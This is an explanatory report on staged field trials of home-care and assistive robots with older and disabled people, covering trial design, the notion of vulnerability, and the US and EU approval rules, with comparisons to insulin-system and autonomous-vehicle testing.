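# Staged Field Trials of Autonomous and Learning Systems with Older and Disabled People

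## What a staged field trial is and who takes part

A staged field trial tests a system where people will actually use it, and each stage lets the system reach more people, work for longer, or work with less supervision. Robots that help old and disabled people at home now go through trials outside the laboratory. By November 2025, a team at the University of New Hampshire had put an autonomous care robot into the homes of people with dementia. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes pilots with five families, about six months each, in which the robot gives reminders and safety alerts tailored to each household. One man asked for a daily reminder about his walking shoes and later found it intrusive. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who leads the robot's development, called it "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". Rules for such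 trials therefore have to account for a machine that its own developers consider unfinished, working without constant supervision around people who may not notice a fault or may have forgotten it by evening.

### Why a laboratory test does not settle the matter

In a laboratory, engineers choose the room, the lighting and the tasks, and someone stands nearby to reset the machine, but a home offers none of this. In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) class both private homes and care homes as extreme environments for robots. Changing daylight interferes with the cameras, pets and visitors come and go, a walking frame stands where the floor was clear an hour ago, and the television drowns out spoken commands. They write that field studies repeatedly find that such details change how people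 use robots, often in ways that laboratory work did not predict.

Some of the surprises are ordinary. One team took a Stretch robot, a wheeled mast with a single arm, to older residents to try out small jobs such as bringing a cup of water. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) reports that during the sessions the team found the speaker too quiet and the onboard camera not good enough for remote operation. The researchers added three cameras and a Bluetooth speaker, then changed the voice and slowed it to 70 per cent after participants commented on it.

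Long trials are harder to run than short ones, but they can reveal problems that short ones miss. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), on robots that guide people through therapy exercises, lists what a long trial requires: running reliably with little help from researchers, coping with different rooms and networks, keeping data from one session to the next, and recovering from hardware and software failures. Novelty also wears off, so users' enthusiasm in the first week is poor evidence of how they will feel in the sixth month. A week of testing will also almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 500 days of use.

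Care homes and private homes differ from each other too. The last two columns here condense the comparison by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues.

| | Laboratory | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Researchers, throughout | Staff on site, with scheduled rounds and a set route for raising an alarm | Family or visiting carers, often with long gaps between visits |
| Layout | Researchers choose it and keep it still | Repeated room types, though furniture and equipment move | Different in every home, and changing over time |
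| Help with a stuck machine | The engineers who built it | Care staff with some training, some in-house technical support | Remote support, a helpful neighbour, or nobody |
| Mobility aids | Only those the test calls for | Many walkers, wheelchairs and hoists, in corridors and rooms | Fewer, but in less predictable places |
| Rules of the place | University safety and research rules | Aged care regulation, infection control, accreditation | Mainly consumer, tenancy, privacy and general safety law |

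A robot that does well in a care home is not necessarily ready for a private home, because its success may depend partly on staff who will not be there. Help from relatives can matter in the same way. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) put an autonomous therapy robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week, and family members often helped to start the sessions. The results therefore apply less directly to someone who lives alone.

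### Systems that change during the trial

The thing under test may itself change before the trial ends. How it changes affects what the trial can establish.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls fixed software "locked" when the same input always produces the same output and use does not alter the model. Locked software can still perform worse over time because the home changes. The FDA uses the term "data drift" when the inputs a model receives come to differ from those it received before. For example, a participant's speech may become less clear over six months.

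A learning system is one whose behaviour changes with data, either during use or through updates trained on data from use. Software that adapts to one household always counts, because it changes during use with data from that household, such as which chair the person sits in or how close the person likes the robot to come. Software that its maker updates changes when a new version arrives, usually in every home. It counts if the maker trained the update on data from use, but not if the update only fixes a bug.

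Real products mix these. When FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in 2019, the AI software it had allowed onto the market was typically locked. FDA now has a procedure for planned changes, set out in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A maker submits a plan describing future modifications, the methods for testing them and an assessment of their impact, and the agency reviews it together with the device. In the December 2024 text of that guidance, FDA asked makers to state whether a change would be the same on all devices or differ by clinical site or patient and, separately, whether software would make the change automatically or a person would be involved. Separating the two questions is useful for cases like New Hampshire, where the robot differs from home to home but the engineers do much of the tailoring themselves.

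Suppose twenty homes each host a robot for six months. If the software is fixed, the trial tests the same system in every home. If an update is installed in all twenty homes overnight, the earlier evidence concerns a slightly different system, and a bad update reaches everyone at once. If each robot adapts to its household, the trial ends with twenty slightly different systems, each tested in only one home, and a fault can develop in one home and appear in no other. This is one reason to make personalisation transparent and reversible, with controls to reset, pause or review what the system has learned, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend.

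### Vulnerability as a relation between person and situation

A vulnerable participant is a person less able to refuse, notice, report or escape harm in a trial because of age, disability, illness or dependence on others. The same person can be vulnerable in one trial but not in another, or in month six of a trial but not in month one.

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may be able to decide whether to let a robot bring water but not whether to accept six months of camera recording, or may be able to weigh the recording decision in the morning but not at night. Frailty also depends on what the person encounters. A nudge from a robot's wheeled base that bruises one adult may put another in hospital with a broken hip.

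Dependence on the device is easier to miss because it grows when a trial goes well, and it can leave participants more exposed to a failure than they were at the start. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a visit to Brenda and Brian Marquis, one of the New Hampshire couples. Brian has dementia, and the robot prompts him to eat, drink and wash. Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she feared leaving him too long. Now she leaves him with the robot while she goes to the shop or a mahjong game. This benefits them both, but it also means that Brian may be alone if the robot breaks down, whereas in its first week Brenda would probably have been in the next room.

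Reporting a fault can also be difficult. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, tested a prototype with five people with dementia and found that its speech recognition often failed to recognize what they said. If people complain about the robot mainly by speaking to it, those it serves worst will have the fewest complaints recorded, so a log with few complaints is very weak evidence that the robot works well.

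Grigis, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, reviewed 79 policy documents and found that they tended to name vulnerable groups instead of defining vulnerability, and to tie the idea to informed consent. The Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known set of principles for medical research, has moved away from listing such groups. Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis (2025), in *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*, report that the 2000 revision gave five examples of vulnerable groups, the 2013 revision gave none, and the 2024 revision treats vulnerability as something that can depend on context and change over time. The World Medical Association (WMA), which issues the Declaration, now writes of people "in a situation of more vulnerability as research participants".

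Critics object to labelling whole groups as vulnerable. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* argues that people age so differently that a statistical link between age and illness does not establish that a given old person is vulnerable. The review *The concept of vulnerability in aged care* finds that some scholars call such labels too broad and others call them too narrow. In a home trial, the label "older people" can be both, because it includes a fit retired engineer of 75 and leaves out the exhausted daughter who lives in the house and never enrolled. Labels are also hard to remove, and *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* notes that the usual way to protect a labelled group is to keep it out of research. About one in three patients with a hip fracture also has cognitive impairment, yet according to *Improving the inclusion of an under-served group in trials*,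 eight in ten randomised trials of hip fracture care exclude or ignore such patients, so doctors treat them using evidence from other people.

Ethics committees, the independent bodies that review research on people, still tend to prefer group labels because they are simpler to apply, as Grigis and colleagues acknowledge. A committee reads the plan before anyone has enrolled, and it can check for a label such as "people with dementia". The label shows that the plan needs closer review, but not what to change in it. If a participant cannot report faults, somebody else has to check the robot regularly; if a participant depends on the robot, the household needs a carer on call in case it fails. The situational account is therefore more useful for designing a trial, and a label can serve as a prompt to apply it.

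### Three existing templates

Medical device trials test whether a product with a medical purpose is safe and works. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) describes a current trial of whether a device in the home can help people with cognitive impairment take their medication as prescribed. The people exposed are participants who meet written entry criteria and who agree to join, or whose legally authorized representative agrees for them. A sponsor, the company or institution that initiates the trial, is responsible for it, and an investigator, usually a clinician, runs it at each site. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews the plan, and a regulator also reviews it for riskier devices.

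Autonomous vehicle pilots test a driving system on public roads. Passengers choose to ride and any safety driver is doing a job, but pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists encounter the car without being asked. The company runs the pilot under the authority of a transport regulator, such as California's Department of Motor Vehicles, normally without an ethics committee. Old and disabled people are mostly involved as passengers, or as pedestrians who need longer to cross. This report includes the pilots as a template because companies routinely change the software while a pilot is running.

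Assistive robotics studies usually test a prototype, often to find out whether people can live with it at all. *Feasibility of a Novel Socially Assistive Robot With Smart Sensing* (Arthanat, 2025), for instance, presents the New Hampshire pilot as a step towards a randomised trial. These studies expose a handful of participants, their carers and any visitors to the robot. A university team runs the study and an ethics committee reviews its plan, often with no product regulator involved. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe a regulatory grey zone in which suppliers present many systems in private homes as consumer or lifestyle technology even when they influence care.

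### An invented trial: one fetching robot, twenty homes

An invented trial of a household robot illustrates the remaining terms. The robot resembles the Stretch in *Situated Participatory Design*, which is 141 centimetres tall and lifts up to 1.5 kilograms. The robot in the example brings water, spectacles or a telephone and picks things up from the floor, but it does not carry hot drinks or medicines. Its maker sends an update every month, and the robot also learns where each household keeps things and how close to come.

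Twenty people over 70 take part, one in each home. Eight live alone, six have dementia, and nine use a walking frame. Each home has the robot for six months, counted as 180 days. Exposure is measured in home-days, where one home-day is one day of the robot operating in one home. The full trial comes to 3,600 home-days.

A stage is a period of the trial with fixed limits on who meets the system, where and for how long, and a set level of supervision. In stage one, the robot works in four homes for 30 days, only in the kitchen and living room, and a researcher is present whenever it moves. All four participants live with someone. In stage two, the same homes continue for another 30 days while a remote operator watches through the cameras and can halt the robot. In stage three, the other sixteen homes join and nobody watches live, but the robot sends a record of its activity every night. Because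 those sixteen homes start 60 days after the first four, the whole trial lasts about eight months.

A gate is the evidence and the decision required before a trial begins or moves to its next stage. To leave stage one, the team must show that the stop button worked every time the researchers pressed it and that the robot injured nobody. A named group outside the company must then agree to go on, and it must be free to refuse even if the results are good.

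An adverse event is any harm to a participant during the trial, whether or not the system caused it. If a woman slips in the bathroom while the robot is on its charger, the team records an adverse event. Recording every harm prevents the people who built the robot from choosing which falls to record. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when the robot drops a bottle in front of her walking frame and she sees it in time.

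A stopping rule is a condition, written down before the trial, for pausing or ending the trial for one person or for everyone. In this trial, if the robot plays a part in a fall, it is paused in that home, and a second such fall in any home pauses all twenty robots. For smaller failures, the robot switches to a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour that has already been tested. When it loses track of the person, it stops, lowers its arm and waits.

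Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version or undoing a change it has made. If the robot starts to approach people from behind after the third monthly update, the team restores the previous version in every home. In one home, the robot might learn to leave the water on a low stool because the participant once put it there, so that she now has to bend for it. Restoring last month's software may leave that habit in place, and the team then has to find and erase what the robot learned in her home.

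## Who must give permission before a trial begins

The permission a robot needs before a trial in someone's home depends mainly on how the law classifies it and only partly on how dangerous it is. The fetching robot in the invented trial could need an application to the FDA, a testing plan agreed with a European authority, a university committee's approval, or no permission. The requirement depends largely on what the robot's maker claims it is for and who pays for the study. In Europe, it also depends on which part of the robot learns.

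### Ethics committees in the United States

The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with people, requires researchers to get an ethics committee's approval before most studies that put participants at risk. According to *§ 46.101 To what does this policy apply?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the policy covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, provided that the agency has adopted it. The rule therefore applies to a university team with a federal grant but not to a company that pays for its own trial of a non-medical robot, even if both test the same robot with the same people in the same rooms.

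Institutions and states fill part of this gap. *Investigational Devices*, the University of California, San Francisco's guidance for its researchers, requires committee review of all research involving people. Maryland applies the federal protections to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. But the federal rules define research narrowly, as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge, so a company that watches twenty households to find bugs can argue that it is only testing a product.

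A committee that reviews a trial has to judge whether the risk is more than minimal. Minimal risk means harm no more likely or severe than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations, but the definition does not specify whose daily life. A realistic chance of a broken hip is clearly more than minimal compared with a healthy adult's daily risk, whereas almost any robot would add little to the daily risk of a woman who already falls twice a month. The healthy adult is the better comparison for home trials, because otherwise the frailest participants would get the lightest review.

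### When the FDA must also agree

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. To test an unapproved device on people, a sponsor needs an investigational device exemption (IDE). The eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability* applies the IDE rules to all clinical investigations of a device's safety and effectiveness, with a few exceptions. A company that calls its robot a medical device must therefore involve an ethics committee in its trial, even if it receives no federal funding.

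The rules divide these studies by risk. A significant risk device is one that could seriously harm a participant's health, safety or welfare. Its sponsor must apply to both the FDA and an ethics committee. *21 CFR Part 812*, a summary of the rules, gives the FDA's initial review period as 30 days. If the FDA raises no objection in that time, the application no longer delays the study. At UCSF, the committee will not approve such a study until the FDA has.

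A nonsignificant risk study needs no application to the FDA. The sponsor briefly explains to the committee why the risk is not significant, labels the device as investigational, obtains consent, monitors the study and keeps records. The study then legally counts as having an approved IDE. The FDA can override this and require an application, but it may not hear of the study unless something goes wrong.

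The sponsor first judges which category applies, and the committee can disagree. For a home robot, the category should depend on the participants as well as the machine. In the hypothetical trial, nine of the twenty participants use a walking frame, so a committee that looked only at the robot's weight and speed could easily put the trial in the wrong category.

Tests that are fully exempt from the IDE rules include consumer preference tests and tests of a modification, but only if they are not meant to determine safety or effectiveness and put nobody at risk. A maker could use this exemption to ask people which of two voices they prefer. It would be hard to use for a monthly update that changes how the robot approaches someone, because the maker would try such an update in four homes first to find out whether it is safe.

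### Why a reminder or companion robot may fall outside device law

A robot that keeps someone company or reminds them to drink may have no medical purpose in law, and the FDA often does not pursue borderline cases. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance the agency issued in January, states that the FDA's device centre does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices. To qualify, a product must be intended only for general wellness, which includes relaxation, sleep and mental acuity. It must not pierce the skin, be an implant, or use a technology, such as a laser, that could be unsafe without specific controls.

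A small change in wording can therefore turn a wellness claim into a medical claim, such as when a maker advertises a tabletop companion as a treatment for dementia instead of a way to stay mentally sharp. Features also matter, because the policy does not cover a product that monitors a disease or whose alerts recommend a specific clinical action.

According to the guidance, falling under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally oversees products that are not devices. It can act against dangerous goods but has no general power to approve products before sale. If a company sells a robot that fetches things as a convenience for anyone, without mentioning health, the robot is probably not a device and would not need the wellness exception to avoid FDA oversight.

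### Clinical investigations in the European Union

The definition of a medical device in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation includes products intended to compensate for a disability. A robot sold to fetch things for people who cannot bend or walk far may well meet that definition.

To run a clinical investigation of such a device, a sponsor applies to the authority in each Member State where the trial will take place, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. If the device is in the highest risk class, or is invasive and above the lowest class, the sponsor must wait for the authority to authorise the trial, normally within 45 days of accepting the application as complete. A trial of a non-invasive device below the highest risk class can begin as soon as the authority accepts the application, unless national law is stricter or the ethics committee has refused. A fetching robot's trial would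 normally begin this way, with the ethics committee as the main check on it.

### Article 60 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own rules for real-world testing, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Real-world testing means temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, before it goes on the market. *Article 60*, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the company to write a testing plan covering the objectives, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring, and to submit it to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale.

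If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow this. The rule stops a slow office from holding up research indefinitely, but it also means that a trial with people who have dementia could begin without any official having read the plan. This is a practical risk, because EU legislators gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act in 2026.

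A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The invented trial lasts about eight months, so it would need that extension. Because the extension requires notice but no new approval, an authority that allowed the first period by not responding may never have made a decision about the trial.

The company must also register the test in an EU database, put qualified people in charge of oversight, and obtain informed consent as Article 61 specifies. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and after a serious incident the company has to fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

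One condition in Article 60 is that people who belong to "vulnerable groups due to their age or disability" must be "appropriately protected". The article does not define appropriate protection, and it identifies these people by their group. A company could satisfy an inattentive authority by noting that its participants are over 70 and promising to take care. A useful plan would specify who checks the robot in the eight homes where a participant lives alone.

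Article 60 also preserves any ethical review that other laws require, but it doesn't add one. If a country requires ethics committee approval only for medical research, a company can test a high-risk companion robot there with the authority's approval and without a committee's.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emotion recognition. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to high-risk AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the Medical Devices Regulation. Testing under Article 60 does not replace a clinical investigation, so a sponsor testing a high-risk medical robot may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

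The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU writes corresponding requirements into each product's own law. Legislators moved machinery so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping laws for one machine. The move also took robots that are legally machines out of Article 60 just as that article opened to other products, and the Omnibus created a separate provision for these robots.

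That provision, Article 60a, lets each Member State choose whether to allow such testing. A country that does must adopt a framework of rules and notify the European Commission before using it. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, among them consent, oversight, the time limit and the protection of people vulnerable because of age or disability.

Article 60a is stricter than Article 60 in one respect, because the company and the authority must agree on the testing plan. The Article 60 rule that treats 30 days' silence as approval does not apply. But Article 60a also omits the duty to register the test and the condition that the system's outputs be reversible. A country could add both to its framework, and the reversibility condition would be sensible for a robot that learns household habits.

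If a country adopts no framework, the AI Act provides no authority with which a company can agree a plan for testing a high-risk robot in people's homes. The company can still apply for a place in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing programme that every Member State must have running by August 2027. However, sandboxes will be open to machinery only to the extent that the EU has put the AI requirements into machinery law.

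Under the Act's definition of real-world testing, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* prints beside the new provision, a test does not count as a product launch if it meets the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. The definition does not mention Article 60a, so it is unclear whether tests under that article are also exempt. The practical effect is probably small, since most of the Act's launch requirements do not apply to machinery, but a careful company would want the authority's view in writing.

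### Which home robots are high-risk

The Act classes AI in products as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the law covering the product must require an outside body to assess it. Using AI near a frail person does not by itself make a robot high-risk.

Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, explains that machinery law lets manufacturers assess most machinery themselves and requires an outside assessor for only six categories. Two of the six concern machine learning. They cover safety components and built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function.

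Whether the invented robot is high-risk depends on its design. The robot learns how close to come to each person. If this learned distance is all that keeps it from hitting anyone, machine learning is ensuring a safety function, an outside body must assess that system, and the robot is high-risk. If a fixed sensor always stops the robot half a metre from a person, whatever it has learned, the learned distance affects only comfort, and the manufacturer can probably do the assessment itself. This rule rewards good engineering, since a fixed stop is easier to test than a distance that differs in every home.

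The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it might also cover models that finished learning beforehand and then stayed fixed. On the broader reading, a fixed neural network that detects people and stops the robot would need outside assessment, so the requirement would affect many robots that this report does not count as learning systems.

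In the Omnibus, the European Union also narrowed what counts as a safety component. The term excludes AI that serves only convenience or user assistance and has no bearing on safety, but it covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Home robots can be hard to classify under these provisions. For example, a robot that learns to leave water on a low stool is providing a convenience, but if a woman loses her balance bending for the glass, the robot's choice could also be considered a safety matter.

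A robot can also be high-risk because of what it infers about people. A companion robot that infers sadness from a person's face is performing emotion recognition, a use listed in Annex III. It would generally be high-risk for that reason even if it never moved, and Article 60 would apply to its trial.

### What machinery law requires from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, governs machine design and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess risks, including foreseeable hazards from the way the machine will learn. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and nothing it learns may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their decisions, which the manufacturer must keep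 for a year, and the log of safety software versions must be kept for five years. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

These requirements would help a trial team considerably. The team could use the limit on movement to keep a robot in the kitchen and living room during stage one, and the software log to check which version was running when someone fell. But the regulation doesn't require anyone to approve a trial, or to check who the participants are, how many homes start at once or whether a researcher is present. Even an outside assessor examines only the product, not the study.

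The regulation exempts machines built for research only if they are for temporary use in laboratories, so a prototype tested in a participant's home is not exempt. It also applies from a machine's first use for its intended purpose, even if the organisation that built it never sells it. On a plain reading, a university that places a robot it has built in a family's home must first make it meet the full safety requirements. A team could reply that a supervised trial is not yet ordinary use. This question matters most for university prototypes like the one in New Hampshire.

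The Machinery Regulation also excludes household appliances that are covered by EU rules on electrical safety or radio equipment, such as robot vacuum cleaners. It is much less clear whether the fetching robot is a household appliance, but a manufacturer that treats it as one avoids the regulation's rules on learning.

Technical standards give manufacturers more detail. The international standards body ISO (2014) published ISO 13482 for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots such as the fetching robot. The second edition, in final draft in mid-2026, extends to service robots in personal and commercial use and addresses physical contact between robots and people. It does not cover medical uses, so it would not apply to a servant robot that its manufacturer relabelled as a medical device. Following a standard is voluntary. Where the EU has formally recognised a standard, a product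 that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, but this does not amount to permission for a trial.

The dates are staggered, and the requirements for high-risk AI come last.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Real-world testing under Article 60 |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III, such as emotion recognition |
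| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products such as medical devices, and matching requirements in machinery law |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms the August 2026 date for Article 60. For the next two years, then, a company can test a medical robot against requirements that do not yet bind it. The Commission still has to write the matching requirements for machinery, so a country that adopts an Article 60a framework early would supervise tests against rules that are not yet in machinery law.

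### Permits for autonomous vehicles

Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles before they test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads, and they must show that they can pay for injuries. Carrying passengers requires separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Testing without a safety driver requires a further permit. Other states demand less, and US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking federal approval. In Europe, national law usually governs road tests, and in Germany the federal motor transport authority must approve them.

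The permit lets the state decide whether a trial on a public road can begin, which it cannot do for most home robots. The authority makes that decision partly on behalf of pedestrians, who never agreed to take part. A robot enters a home because somebody there agreed to have it. This is a good reason to treat home robots differently from road trials when that person is also the one at risk, but a much weaker reason when a daughter signs for the robot and her father, who has dementia, lives with it.

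The Omnibus has brought the two templates closer together in Europe. EU vehicle law was already in Section B of Annex I, so Article 60a can now cover both autonomous cars and high-risk household robots. The text seems to have been written with cars in mind, since it requires authorities to remove practical obstacles to using public infrastructure but has no specific provisions on private homes.

### One robot under three descriptions

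The fetching robot in the following comparison is the same throughout, with the same arm, software and twenty participants. Only its maker's description changes.

| Description | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A medical device that helps people manage after a stroke | An ethics committee, and the FDA too if the risk is significant | An ethics committee and an application to the national authority, plus Article 60 if the AI is high-risk |
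| A machine that fetches and carries at home | The law treats it as a consumer product | The maker's own assessment, or an outside body's if learning ensures a safety function; a plan under Article 60a if the robot is high-risk and the country has a framework |
| A consumer product that saves you getting up | Nobody, unless federal money, a university's policy or state law brings in an ethics committee | Nobody, if the robot counts as a household appliance; otherwise as for a machine |

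If the robot is a medical device, an ethics committee must always approve the trial. In the United States, a company that successfully argues that its robot poses a nonsignificant risk needs only that approval, and it can choose the committee because independent committees review studies for a fee. In Europe, the company must also apply to the national authority, though the authority usually does not have to authorise the trial if the robot is non-invasive.

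If the robot is regulated as a machine in Europe, it can enter its first home without any authority reviewing the trial. If a fixed sensor keeps it away from people, it is probably not high-risk. In that case, neither Article 60 nor Article 60a applies, and the manufacturer signs its own declaration that the robot is safe. If the robot is high-risk but the country has adopted no framework, an outside body must assess the learned safety system, but no authority examines the plan for the trial in the twenty homes.

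The widest gap in permission requirements is for consumer products in the United States. A company that pays for its own trial and makes no medical claims can skip the supervised stages and put the robot in all twenty homes on the first day, even if six of the participants have dementia. A company can also deliver a humanoid robot to early customers this way, and their households discover its faults by using it. European law gives the company less choice because it classifies a product as a machine based on its moving parts and motor, regardless of how the company advertises it.

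The way a company describes a robot does not change the risk of a fall, and Brian Marquis would be just as alone with a broken robot if its maker had sold it as a convenience. There is still a reasonable case for letting the description affect who must give permission. People rely on medical claims when they decide about their health, so a company that makes such claims should have to prove them, and regulators do not have the staff to inspect every wheeled device.

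Lawsuits and recalls, which are usually expected to punish a company that harms people, work only if someone notices the harm, connects it to the robot and reports it. Review before a trial therefore matters most for participants who cannot do these things. A company can hire an independent ethics committee even where no law requires one. University researchers have a further incentive to seek ethical approval, since most journals will not publish a study of people without it, but a company that never meant to publish does not have that incentive.

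## How exposure is increased step by step

Permission to begin a trial usually doesn't specify how quickly the system may reach more people or work with nobody watching. In medical device trials, sponsors move to the next stage by showing that they have dealt with a list of hazards. California makes car companies drive a set number of miles at each stage. Robotics researchers broadly agree on the order of the stages but have no common standard for when a system can move from one to the next.

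### Insulin delivery, from hospital to home

An automated insulin delivery system, often called an artificial pancreas, consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. Too much insulin can cause a seizure, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The system controls dosing all night while its user sleeps, so testing it poses much the same problem as testing a home robot. In November 2012, the FDA issued detailed, non-binding guidance that set out a sequence for these trials.

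Testing an artificial pancreas starts without patients. The developer checks that the software matches the intended algorithm and can run the software on simulated glucose readings, including values outside the expected range. According to FDA's *Clinical Studies and the Development of the Artificial Pancreas*, computer models and animal studies can reveal a great deal, but only clinical studies show whether the device works as intended in the real world.

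The first patients use the system in a hospital or research centre, for a short time and in small numbers. A medical team watches them and can step in before their glucose becomes dangerous. The FDA sets no fixed number of patients, because the number depends on the hazards and how well the system handles them. The researchers test the system with meals, exercise and blocked tubing, then combine these stresses to better reflect life at home.

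Researchers also introduce faults on purpose. Glucose sensors sometimes fail, and may even show glucose rising when it is falling, which could lead the algorithm to give insulin to someone who already has too much. The FDA suggests entering false readings into the system to see how it responds. The readings can be too high, too low, moving in the wrong direction or changing at a biologically impossible speed, and the sensor can also stop sending readings, briefly or permanently. The team repeats the errors at high and low glucose levels, while laboratory blood tests show the true level. A nurse is therefore present for faults that might otherwise first appear at home overnight.

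A study should move to a less supervised setting when the sponsor has shown that the system adequately mitigates all known or reasonably expected hazards. In particular, the system should be able to detect and compensate for sensor errors before the move. The new setting might be a hotel or a diabetes camp, where patients choose more of their own activities but staff remain on site. Supervision then decreases gradually. These later studies should last long enough for patients to replace the sensor and other disposable parts, and can include prolonged exercise or periods without food.

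The last stage before approval is the pivotal study, the main test of safety and effectiveness. Adults use the finished system at home, and children may also use it at school and while playing sports. If the sponsor changes the system before this stage, it may need a bridging study to show that the earlier results still apply. The sponsor of a robot with monthly updates would have to consider whether each update requires such a study.

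The sequence is somewhat flexible. A sponsor with good enough evidence from elsewhere can skip a stage. It can also submit its plans for the last two stages together, and the FDA may approve the pivotal study on condition that the earlier one meets agreed criteria. This saves time without lowering the standard, because the sponsor has to commit to the criteria before it sees the results. Sponsors also write their stopping rules in advance.

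The team behind the invented fetching robot could also introduce deliberate faults, such as telling the robot that the floor is clear when an empty walking frame stands in the way, or cutting the network connection halfway through a delivery. But a gate based on known hazards covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. An engineer would probably list a blocked camera, but not a robot that learns to leave water on a low stool. Finding such problems takes a lot of ordinary use, which California's rules for cars require.

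### Cars, from a safety driver to paying passengers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to operate commercially, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Permits for driverless cars are tied to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as the area, road types, speeds, weather and time of day.

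| Step | What the company needs first |
|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | A DMV testing permit |
| Test with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver, and data on how the cars performed |
| Carry the public free of charge, with or without a driver | The matching DMV testing permit, a pilot permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission and each passenger's consent |
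| Charge for rides without a driver | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case, a DMV deployment permit and the commission's approval |
| Widen a driverless commercial service | 25,000 test miles, an updated safety case and an updated passenger safety plan |

The mileage figures are for ordinary cars. Driverless lorries need ten times as many miles at each testing stage.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that removes the safety driver to monitor the car's condition continuously, employ remote staff who can immobilise it, and answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Few households with a robot on trial have a similar emergency phone line, although it would cost far less than keeping a researcher in the home.

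The company also reports its collisions, system failures and hard braking over the previous year. To operate commercially, it must then submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover the vehicle's AI, cybersecurity and operations, among other things. The DMV can consult outside experts about it. However, the law blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules do not define unreasonable risk. The mileage requirements also set no maximum failure rate.

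The two testing stages add up to 100,000 miles for an ordinary car. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on US roads, so this much testing reveals almost nothing about how often the cars would kill someone. It would reveal more common faults, such as braking for shadows or getting stuck at junctions. A minimum number of home-days could likewise catch faults nobody had listed, but only common ones.

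The rules for widening a test are more useful for home robots. A company testing driverless cars must apply again to enter a new area, use a new type of road, change its hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Before applying, it must complete 25,000 miles with a safety driver, so supervision returns when conditions become harder. The changes that require an application do not include new driving software, but for a robot that learns or receives monthly updates, they should include each new version.

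The DMV can also move a company back a step by cutting a test fleet's size, area or hours, or by requiring a person in the car again. It lifts the restriction once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. It has similar powers over commercial services. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that in November the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. A trial team may be reluctant to act on a worrying result if it can only continue or stop altogether, and the option of a smaller step back makes that decision easier.

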